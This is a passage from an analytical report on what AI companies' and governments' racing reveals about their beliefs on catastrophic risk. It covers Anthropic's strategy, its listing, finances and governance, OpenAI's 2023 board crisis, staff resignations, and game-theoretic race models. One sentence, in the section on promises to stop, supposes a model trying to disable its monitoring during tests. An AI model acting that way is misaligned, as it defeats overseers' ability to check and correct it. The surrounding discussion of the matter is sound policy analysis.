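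Anthropic's policy requests are harder to judge. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's AI safety law, than the one that passed. But its leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. Cimino explained that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that offering such a bill even as a starting point was a very bad sign. Amodei has since said that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. The value of a company's influence on policy depends on which policies it supports, and the people choosing them have a business to protect.

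Revenue is the most straightforward benefit. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026. Bengio had recently won commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero. A company that spent 1% of Anthropic's new money on safety research could outspend those two governments several times over.

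A company that spent 1% of its revenue on safety research would still have the other 99% to spend. Revenue makes AI safer only if the safety research it funds does more good than the rest of the spending does harm by speeding AI up. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed Anthropic's $500 billion of deals for computing power and its heavy spending on accelerating AI research as reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. He says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicizing the risks, but he doesn't say how large.

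### The charge of safety branding

Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit, lobby and raise money, and some critics object to that reputation. The day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a short declaration, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of using its safety branding to appeal to investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

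*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the center's three main reasons: Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its core advantages, it dropped its commitment to pause on its own, and it has lobbied to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Tegmark and Nate Soares, who think AI may kill everyone, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible.

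The signatories' opinions differ too much for them to have signed because they agree about the size of the danger, so the list of names is poor evidence of how large it is. They also don't need to agree on whether Anthropic's leaders are sincere. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, described the threat as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", and leaders who had convinced themselves of that would believe their own warnings.

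Amodei had already answered several of these charges in an October reply to Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the exchange. Amodei defended the weaker pause policy as necessary flexibility, conceded other mistakes, and listed nine decisions that he said had been commercially costly but made AI safer. Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, which would make those decisions weak evidence of how worried the company is.

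### Leading the race makes it faster

Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, because it can pull others upward with more force, but he acknowledges a drawback: "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. In his October reply, he had said it was "hugely more effective" at the frontier. These claims are compatible, since a company can be at the frontier without leading it. They are harder to reconcile with a comment from Anthropic that Calvin had criticized, "you can't do safety from second place", which was one of the items Amodei agreed the company could have handled better.

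Mowshowitz uses the footnote to argue against the strategy. He says that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race on safety, Anthropic induces its rivals to join both races. He thinks this is not worth it, because the best safety practices anyone can show are still "woefully inadequate" and Anthropic could set much the same example from second place.

The disagreement depends on whether the example a company sets would lower risk by more than competition raises it. In the earlier case, which uses made-up numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if the company stays out and rises to 18.1% if competition leaves one year less for safety research. The example the company sets would have to cut everyone's risk by about 17% to make up for one lost year, and by about 32% to make up for two. The table compares leading with coming second.

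| What the company does | Its example cuts everyone's risk by | Time lost to a faster race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0% | None | 15.0% |
| Comes second | 15% | Six months | 14.0% |
| Leads | 20% | One year | 14.5% |
| Leads without speeding the race up further | 20% | Six months | 13.2% |

On these numbers, taking part is better than staying out, but leading is better than coming second only if it loses little extra time. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei answers that Anthropic's six-year record validates the strategy overall, despite many mistakes. That record is evidence of whether rivals adopted better practices, but not of how fast they would have moved without Anthropic.

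In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, questions whether careful companies could make the risk very small in the time available. He thinks this would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks it would probably also take an international agreement. If he is right, the most careful company could persuade all its competitors to adopt better safety practices and the risk could still be too high.

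### Good intentions and other people's lives

These arguments treat the decision as a matter of adding up risks. Some critics object that good intentions don't give a company the right to impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. By the same reasoning, someone who knows that three others are each planning to poison a man may not poison him first with a weaker dose.

Defenders of the strategy reply that the man would still be in danger if the fourth person walked away, which the comparison leaves out. They also hope that a careful company will make the other companies less dangerous. Amodei adds that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits, which he expects to include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, or leave it to authoritarian governments. These are reasons to think people would be better off, but they don't mean that anyone has consented.

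The fourth person could also warn the man or call the police. Soares, writing as So8res (2026), makes roughly this point about AI in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He isn't sure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely, but he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei has proposed laws that would slow every company down, but Soares is unimpressed, partly because of a television interview in September 2026. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei talked about a former employee's criticisms, and came closest to an answer when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

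That is a strange remark from someone who had put it at 25% a year earlier. He may have become more optimistic, or he may have been choosing his words carefully two months before a stock listing. Either way, an executive who always exaggerates the danger in public would be unlikely to say it.

### What the strategy predicts

A company that follows the frontier-presence strategy should sometimes behave differently from one that is only trying to win. We might expect it to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, use part of any lead for safety work, and publish safety methods that its rivals can use.

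In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think that pushing it forward was desirable. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024, so the early part of this account is probably second-hand, but it fits Amodei's story about holding back the first Claude model to avoid starting a race. Zarkesh also believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere, and that sincerity helps explain the change. People who think their company is the one most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and Zarkesh was disturbed by how reluctant Anthropic had become to risk falling behind.

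Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning by September 2026. Under the older version of the strategy, that would have been a sign that something had gone wrong. Under Amodei's current version, leading is an advantage, so a company would try to lead whether or not it was worried about catastrophe. The change may be wise, but it has removed one way for outsiders to tell a worried company from an unworried one.

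There is better evidence that Anthropic has given up part of a lead for safety. It had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that in the meantime Anthropic let only a small group of partners use them for cyber defense. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Bau contrasts the delay with OpenAI's decision to hold back a much weaker model, GPT-2, in 2019, when OpenAI had little to lose. But a company with no fear of extinction might also hesitate to sell a hacking tool that could cause expensive damage within days, so the decision is good evidence that Anthropic worries about cyberattacks but weaker evidence that it worries about extinction.

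The strategy will probably require larger sacrifices later, when AI systems are more dangerous. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left to give up by then. The company is now experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, compared with two or three days from the company's six-week delay of a training run.

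Publishing safety research is weaker evidence of a company's concern than it looks, because an unworried company would also publish whatever made it look responsible. Sharing a method that the company could have kept for a competitive advantage, such as a cheaper way to make a model reliable, is more revealing. A company that wants to raise everyone's standards should share such methods and withhold discoveries that only make AI more powerful. It should also be pleased when a rival overtakes it on safety, which a company that sells itself as the safest would dislike.

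### A promise to stop

Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Keeping this promise would be very strong evidence of concern, because an unworried developer would have no reason to stop. The promise alone is much weaker evidence, since the company gives up nothing until it has to keep it.

The promise to stop is hard to check because it depends on what the company believes. Suppose one company would stop if it thought the chance of catastrophe had reached 30%, and another says the same but would never stop. Outsiders can't tell them apart as long as both say they think safety is achievable. Even a sincere company could fail to notice that it had passed its stopping point, because its leaders would have to reach a conclusion about their own work that would lose the company a great deal of money. Bengio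 spent years avoiding a similar conclusion with much less money at stake.

The condition is also easy to satisfy. Lifland thinks people could build AI safely if they took many more years. Someone who agreed with him could say that safe AI is possible and still build it too fast for it to be safe. Almost no test result could prove that safety is impossible, so Anthropic could keep this promise without ever stopping.

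A stated trigger would name something that outsiders can observe. A company might say that if a model tried to disable its monitoring in more than a certain share of tests, it would halt training until independent evaluators agreed that it had fixed the problem. *What could be more topical on the EAF* repeats critics' longstanding complaint that Anthropic hasn't explained how it would decide to halt. Amodei's defense of flexibility has some force, because a company that picks a trigger years in advance may pick the wrong one, and have to stop over something harmless while missing a real danger. But the company could revise the trigger publicly and give its reasons.

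Anthropic's embedded evaluators could make such a commitment much more believable. Amodei wants them to verify that companies follow their safety practices and commitments. With an employee's access, they could see whether a model had failed a test, but not whether Amodei has stopped believing that AI can be made safe.

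## How do investors and company structure come between belief and conduct?

An executive who lost faith in making AI safe might still be unable to stop the company. Suppliers would expect payment for the computing power the company had ordered, employees could leave for a competitor, and the board might look for someone more willing to carry on. The racing condition omits these pressures because it treats the benefits of success as the only thing a developer loses by abstaining.

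### The cost of not racing

Let C be whatever else a developer would lose by not racing, such as funding, staff or the founders' control of the company. Racing then looks better than abstaining when:

(1 − p_self)V + C > (p_self − q·p_rival)L

Suppose the worried developer expects nobody else to build advanced AI and counts a catastrophe as a hundred times as bad as success is good. Without C, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 10, so the developer abstains. If C is more than 9.1, it races. It still puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so an observer would be wrong to conclude from the change that it had become more confident.

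A C of 9.1 is very high, though. Success is worth only 1 to this developer, so it would have to mind losing its investors and staff about nine times as much as it values success. Pressure alone therefore doesn't explain well why a developer would race if it thinks it could end the danger by stopping. A much smaller C is enough if the developer thinks a rival might build the technology too.

| Chance that a rival builds it anyway (q) | C needed if the rival is equally risky | C needed if the rival is twice as risky |
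|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.25 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | None |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | None |
| 0.95 | None | None |

C makes no difference to the unworried developer, which would race anyway. Pressure therefore increases only the number of worried developers that race, which makes racing weaker evidence that a developer is unworried. In the earlier example, if pressure raised the number of worried developers that race from 40 in 100 to 80, the chance that a racing developer is worried would rise from 30% to 46%.

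### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's losses

AI companies were under heavy financial pressure in late 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, after the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. Anthropic (2026) reported final proceeds of about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The company also raised $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The previous IPO record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By the end of the first day, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

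Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it raised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that its purchase and lease commitments are about thirteen times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) noted that $213.8 billion of the commitments carry conditions or termination rights, and that some payments run until 2045. The remaining commitments still equal about ten years' revenue at the current rate, so Anthropic can comfortably afford them only if it keeps growing.

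That makes slower growth alarming. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, which would be strong growth for almost any other company, but The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* reported that the slowdown from the previous quarter would probably limit what investors would pay for the shares. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, according to Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026). The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reported that executives briefed major investors at the company's headquarters, partly to calm their concerns.

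OpenAI depends on investors even more. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it was spending more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. A company losing that much has to keep borrowing money or selling shares, which would be harder if it announced that its next model would be a year late.

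This pressure can affect a model's release. On September 18, six days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering launching a model before its IPO to counter OpenAI's momentum (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026, *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had about 13% of the business spending on AI that the payments company Ramp tracks, against about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Some investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic was still the leader, while others thought its lead was too big for Astra to threaten. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors*, wrote that Anthropic had to prove both that Claude was competitive and that the company was willing to move more slowly than it could.

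This report is limited evidence of rushing, because it relies on unnamed sources and doesn't say that Anthropic brought a release date forward. One source said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. The report does show that investors' doubts about market share were under discussion while Anthropic's chief executive was publicly asking everyone to go slower.

A short delay might not cost as much as executives fear. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026), who advises on AI standards, suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, to find out whether using a safeguard would set off a financial crisis. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) put Anthropic's computing costs at 58% of third-quarter revenue, or nearly $10 billion. The company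 would keep paying that during a delay, but it would also keep selling its existing models, and in November it raised enough to pay such a bill about twelve times. Investors may not object, either. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay in training its next model.

A long halt, however, would conflict with the expectation of rapid progress on which Anthropic has sold its shares. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus, the core of the business plan is AI that helps to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Stopping for a year would require its leaders to abandon that plan.

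### What directors owe shareholders

Courts give directors of an ordinary American company a lot of freedom in running the business, although executives sometimes give the impression that the law forces them to put profit first. Directors do owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, which means they must inform themselves properly and can't use their position to enrich themselves. But a board that delayed a product because it might cause a disaster would have little to fear from a lawsuit, since disasters are bad for shareholders too.

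The duty is much stricter when somebody offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth, so in Gadinis's view the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

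Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may turn down such an offer for the public's sake. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not members of the public, can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. A public benefit corporation can therefore slow down for safety more easily than an ordinary company, but few people can force it to.

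Anthropic has gone further by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in choosing directors. Serving on the trust gives its five members no financial stake in the company's success. The trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders elect another three, but the founders hold 50.1% of the votes in the shareholders' elections. The trust also nominates the seventh director, who may have to break a tie, but Ortutay reports that the nominee needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

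Outside investors therefore can't elect any director unless the founders agree. The chip and cloud companies that bought $26.0 billion of shares in November have even less formal power, because their shares generally carry no votes. Any influence investors have over Anthropic comes mostly through the share price, the terms on which they supply chips, and the company's need to raise more money later. So Amodei has less reason than most chief executives to fear that shareholders will dismiss him for being too cautious, and an observer should be able to infer somewhat more from his choices about what he and the other founders want.

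Anthropic's rules also affect who has to accept the argument that AI is coming anyway. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead. Sharma notes that the board and the trust must both approve their case if it relies heavily on the claim that other companies' AI would pose similar risks regardless. This is a real safeguard, but Sharma adds that an outside shareholder would need at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year to enforce the trust's terms in court. Acquiring that stake would cost at least tens of billions of dollars.

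### Whose belief

Real companies contain thousands of people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe, so the single estimate this report has so far given each "developer" is a simplification. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people hold this concern even "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Lawyers encourage companies to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over one that was left out. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, but it accurately attributes the worry to people at the company rather than to the company itself.

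A group's decision can also seem to express a belief that most of its members reject. Suppose three directors are voting on a pause, and each will support it only if they think the risk is serious and a pause would reduce it.

| | Is the risk serious? | Would a pause reduce it? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | No | Continue |
| Second director | No | Yes | Continue |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | Pause |
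| Majority | Yes | Yes | Continue |

The company continues by two votes to one. An outsider might conclude that the board doesn't take the risk seriously, or that it thinks a pause would be useless, but two of the three directors reject the first conclusion and two reject the second. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it can arise even when everyone is rational and honest.

Teams within a company also bargain over decisions. If the safety team wants six months of testing and the sales team wants none, the chief executive may allow two months, which none of them thinks is right. An outsider who tried to infer the company's fear of catastrophe from those two months would mostly be measuring how much influence each team had at the time.

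### The week OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 is the best-known case of a board that had the formal power to change an AI company's course but couldn't use it. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, including the for-profit business that investors had funded. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and investors had no right to remove them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

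On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

Altman wanted his job back, and OpenAI's main investors supported him. Microsoft wanted to keep its access to the technology and the people who made it, so it offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept that offer unless the board resigned. Many of them admired Altman or thought the directors had explained themselves badly. Many also owned shares and were about to sell some in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman's dismissal had put that deal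 in doubt.

Within five days Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

The threat to leave raised both C and q. If the directors had held out, they would have lost nearly all their employees. They might have accepted that, and Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But the employees would have gone on doing much the same work at Microsoft, which already had rights to OpenAI's technology, so destroying the company might not have slowed AI down very much.

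Sutskever's conduct shows how little a single action can reveal about someone's beliefs. He voted to dismiss Altman on Friday, but by Monday he had signed the employees' letter and said that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. By then he had learned that the dismissal might break up OpenAI, but he is unlikely to have changed his mind about the dangers of AI over a weekend.

The crisis was partly about trust, not simply a fight between safety and speed. After the law firm WilmerHale had investigated for the new board, OpenAI announced in 2024 that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development, had caused Altman's dismissal. Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, which would make it hard for them to judge whether it was being careful. Fortune (2026) reported that at the trial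 of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost, former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

Whatever the directors' reasons were, OpenAI's conduct afterwards reflected the wishes of the people who had beaten them. Its product launches in 2024 therefore don't show that OpenAI's leaders had never been very worried, because some of those leaders had just lost their seats.

The law professor Jesse Fried and the researcher Idan Reiter count only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to overrule investors in a for-profit business: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but Fried doesn't think this solves the underlying problem, according to Fortune. Anthropic's trust could end up in the same position as OpenAI's old board. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the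 founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and even if they couldn't, they could threaten to leave. But employees don't always push for speed. More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to help slow down automated AI research.

### Who leaves and who stays

People who find the risk intolerable can refuse to work for an AI company, or resign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the policy after it became public that May.

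He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He had joined in 2022 hoping that it would become more careful as its systems became more powerful, but it had not. So he may have resigned because his opinion of OpenAI fell, even if he thought AI was just as dangerous when he joined. In terms of the racing condition, his estimate of p_self had gone up.

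Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, about two months before the listing, and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Both men gave up influential jobs at companies whose employees can become very rich. Although it takes some nerve to accuse a former employer in public, they probably sacrificed less than Kokotajlo was prepared to, because people who resign usually keep the shares they have earned.

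These departures change what an observer can infer from the people who remain. Suppose 100 worried people and 100 unworried people are qualified for senior jobs at an AI company. Forty of the worried people join and ten later resign, while 60 of the unworried people join and six resign. Of the 84 who remain, 30 are worried, or about 36%, compared with half of those qualified.

Insiders as a group would then be noticeably calmer than the people who might have held their positions. This difference is much weaker evidence about any one insider, since more than a third are still worried and there is usually better evidence about a particular leader. Someone who was 80% sure that a leader was worried, because of warnings going back many years, should still be about 69% sure after allowing for this selection.

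Employees' hope, as well as their fear, affects whether they stay at an AI company. Evan Hubinger, for example, is worried enough about extinction to have publicly backed Coxon, but he still works at Anthropic. If worried people stay only when they think they can make a company safer from the inside, nearly all the worried people who remain will be optimistic about their own influence. Leaders who rise from that group may sincerely believe their warnings and also overestimate how much good they are doing.

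Investors select companies in a similar way. A developer that held back in 2023 would have attracted less money, bought fewer chips and fallen behind, and by 2026 it would no longer have been considered a frontier company. So it's unsurprising that every company at the frontier is racing. An observer who looks only at those companies can't tell how many others were worried enough to slow down.

### Founders chose their investors

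Critics can fairly object that the founders of these companies chose to take investors' money. The founders knew investors would want a return and could have foreseen the pressure. Karpf makes a version of this objection about Amodei. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

Going public was a choice. Wang and colleagues reported that Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, saying that concerns about AI safety made it a bad time. Anthropic was not about to run out of money. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that it already had about $131 billion on hand.

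Still, the objection works better as a criticism of the founders' conduct than as evidence about their beliefs. Suppose a man takes out a large mortgage and then can't afford to leave a job he says is harmful. He is responsible for the mortgage, and we might well blame him for staying, but he may still believe the job is as harmful as he says.

The founders' decision to take investors' money also adds little to what their decision to race already showed. Frontier AI costs billions of dollars a year, so anyone who decided to build it would need rich investors, whether they were worried or not. The terms they accepted are better evidence of what they believed. Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the general votes and set up a trust that doesn't profit from the company, which suggests they foresaw the pressure and wanted some protection from it. Founders who just liked being in charge would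 also have kept the votes, but they would have had less reason to create the trust.

The argument that Anthropic should have foreseen this problem is stronger for its more recent commitments. In 2021 its founders could hardly have predicted that the company would owe $895.4 billion, but by 2026 they knew how expensive it would be to slow down and they kept signing contracts. They may be less worried than they say, or they may think they have to stay at the frontier to make AI safer. A company that expected to need a long pause would at least try to negotiate the right to cancel. About a quarter of Anthropic's commitments by value are subject to conditions or termination rights. It would help to know how many of those rights belong to Anthropic and how many to its suppliers.

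## What do governments reveal by racing, and how do rivals read it?

On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a government's version of the argument that AI is coming anyway. Axios reported him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

In terms of the racing condition, Bessent was claiming that q is close to 1 and that losing to China would be about as bad as anything that could happen. He could have made both claims whether he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or 0.1%, or had never estimated it.

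### Why governments want to go fast

American officials mostly describe AI as a contest with China for wealth and power. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the RAND think tank (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), cites an estimate that AI could be worth as much as $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. It adds that the first country to develop AGI could gain a military advantage and more influence over technical standards.

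The United States also tries to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips. This reveals little about whether the US government fears AI, because it would want China to have fewer chips whether it only wanted to win or was terrified of what a careless rival might build. Beijing may still see the restrictions as aggressive.

China's official statements are milder. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China's State Council announced that the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua, the state news agency, used almost the same words in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In these statements, China neither refuses a pause,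 as Bessent assumed it would, nor offers one, and a government that wasn't worried about AI could have made all of them.

Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. Installing existing AI in factories and hospitals could make a country richer without bringing an uncontrollable AI much closer. A foreign official who looked only at total spending could easily confuse this with an effort to build more advanced models.

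### Why a state is harder to read than a company

Private companies train America's most powerful models, so what people call American racing is partly the government's decision not to stop them. The Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules for AI. That could be because it thinks AI is safe, fears China, or dislikes regulation in general.

Different parts of a government also want different things. China and the United States held their first AI talks as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced the start of a new dialogue, two months after he said the Chinese wouldn't pause. Officials who work mostly on tariffs may see AI differently from generals or scientific advisers, so an outsider who hears from one department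 learns little about the others.

Secrecy makes a government's racing even harder to interpret. A government may have a classified study that puts the risk of catastrophe very high, or a secret weapons program that it is rushing to finish, without its rivals knowing. Company leaders have at least given p(doom) figures, and some of their employees have resigned in public, but presidents and ministers don't usually do either.

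Many officials may have no considered view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were discussing the dangers of AI before they founded OpenAI, but a minister who also deals with taxes and trade may have given them little thought. Donald Trump does have a position, and has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. An official without a position hasn't concluded that AI is safe, and she may support racing because her colleagues do. Her support would then reveal nothing about how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

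### When fear makes restraint stable

In David Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe cancels out, so governments would race no matter how much they feared it. In other models, fear has more effect on whether they race.

Abraham and colleagues imagine two countries that each choose, once and at the same time, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them will certainly develop AGI. The winner gets A and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from the extra danger.

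Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. The table shows what a country can expect to get.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | Normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Normal pace | 66 | 46 |
| Normal pace | Accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50, although they could have had 60 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country whose rival keeps to the normal pace does better by keeping to it too. Mutual restraint is then stable, which happens whenever:

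c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right side is what a country gains by improving its chance of winning, here 16. But both countries may still accelerate even if c is greater than 16. If its rival accelerates, a country loses c whether or not it joins in, so it compares 30 for joining in with 14 for holding back.

If its rival will accelerate with probability r, a country does better to hold back when c(1 − r) is more than 16. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000. A worried government thinks acceleration adds a 10% chance of one, so its c is 100, and it should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 84% likely to accelerate. An unworried government thinks acceleration adds only a 0.1% chance, so its c is 1, and it should accelerate even if it is certain its rival won't. If both governments thought their rival was about as likely to accelerate as not, an observer could tell them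 apart by what they did.

The model also has a version with many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. With c at 10 and both countries committed to a fixed pace, holding back has to be worth 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is 50%, it has to be worth 6 more.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the benefits and dangers and have the same information. Real governments differ greatly in their views and information. Two countries might each privately put c at 30 and still race, because each thinks the other puts it at 10.

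### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a country would choose to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, racing makes a country more likely to win, but a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while one that pauses and still wins does so safely. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the harm of a catastrophe, C, on the same scale. The table shows how large C must be before one of two equally capable countries would pause.

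| Situation | C needed if the rival pauses | C needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The loser gets nothing, with twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When the loser gets nothing, both countries race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to. In earlier examples, a catastrophe was a hundred times as bad as success was good. A government that saw the stakes that way would pause here whatever its rival did, so racing would be strong evidence that a government wasn't very worried.

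That conclusion depends on the generous assumption that a country pausing while its rival races still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, so its pause reduces the danger from 15% to about 12%. If pausing ended its chances altogether, the danger would be 15% whether it paused or raced, so the risk of catastrophe wouldn't affect its choice and it would race. The model also ties speed to danger, so racing that added only 0.1% to the risk would barely be faster than pausing. It therefore can't properly describe an unworried government, which thinks racing is both fast and nearly safe.

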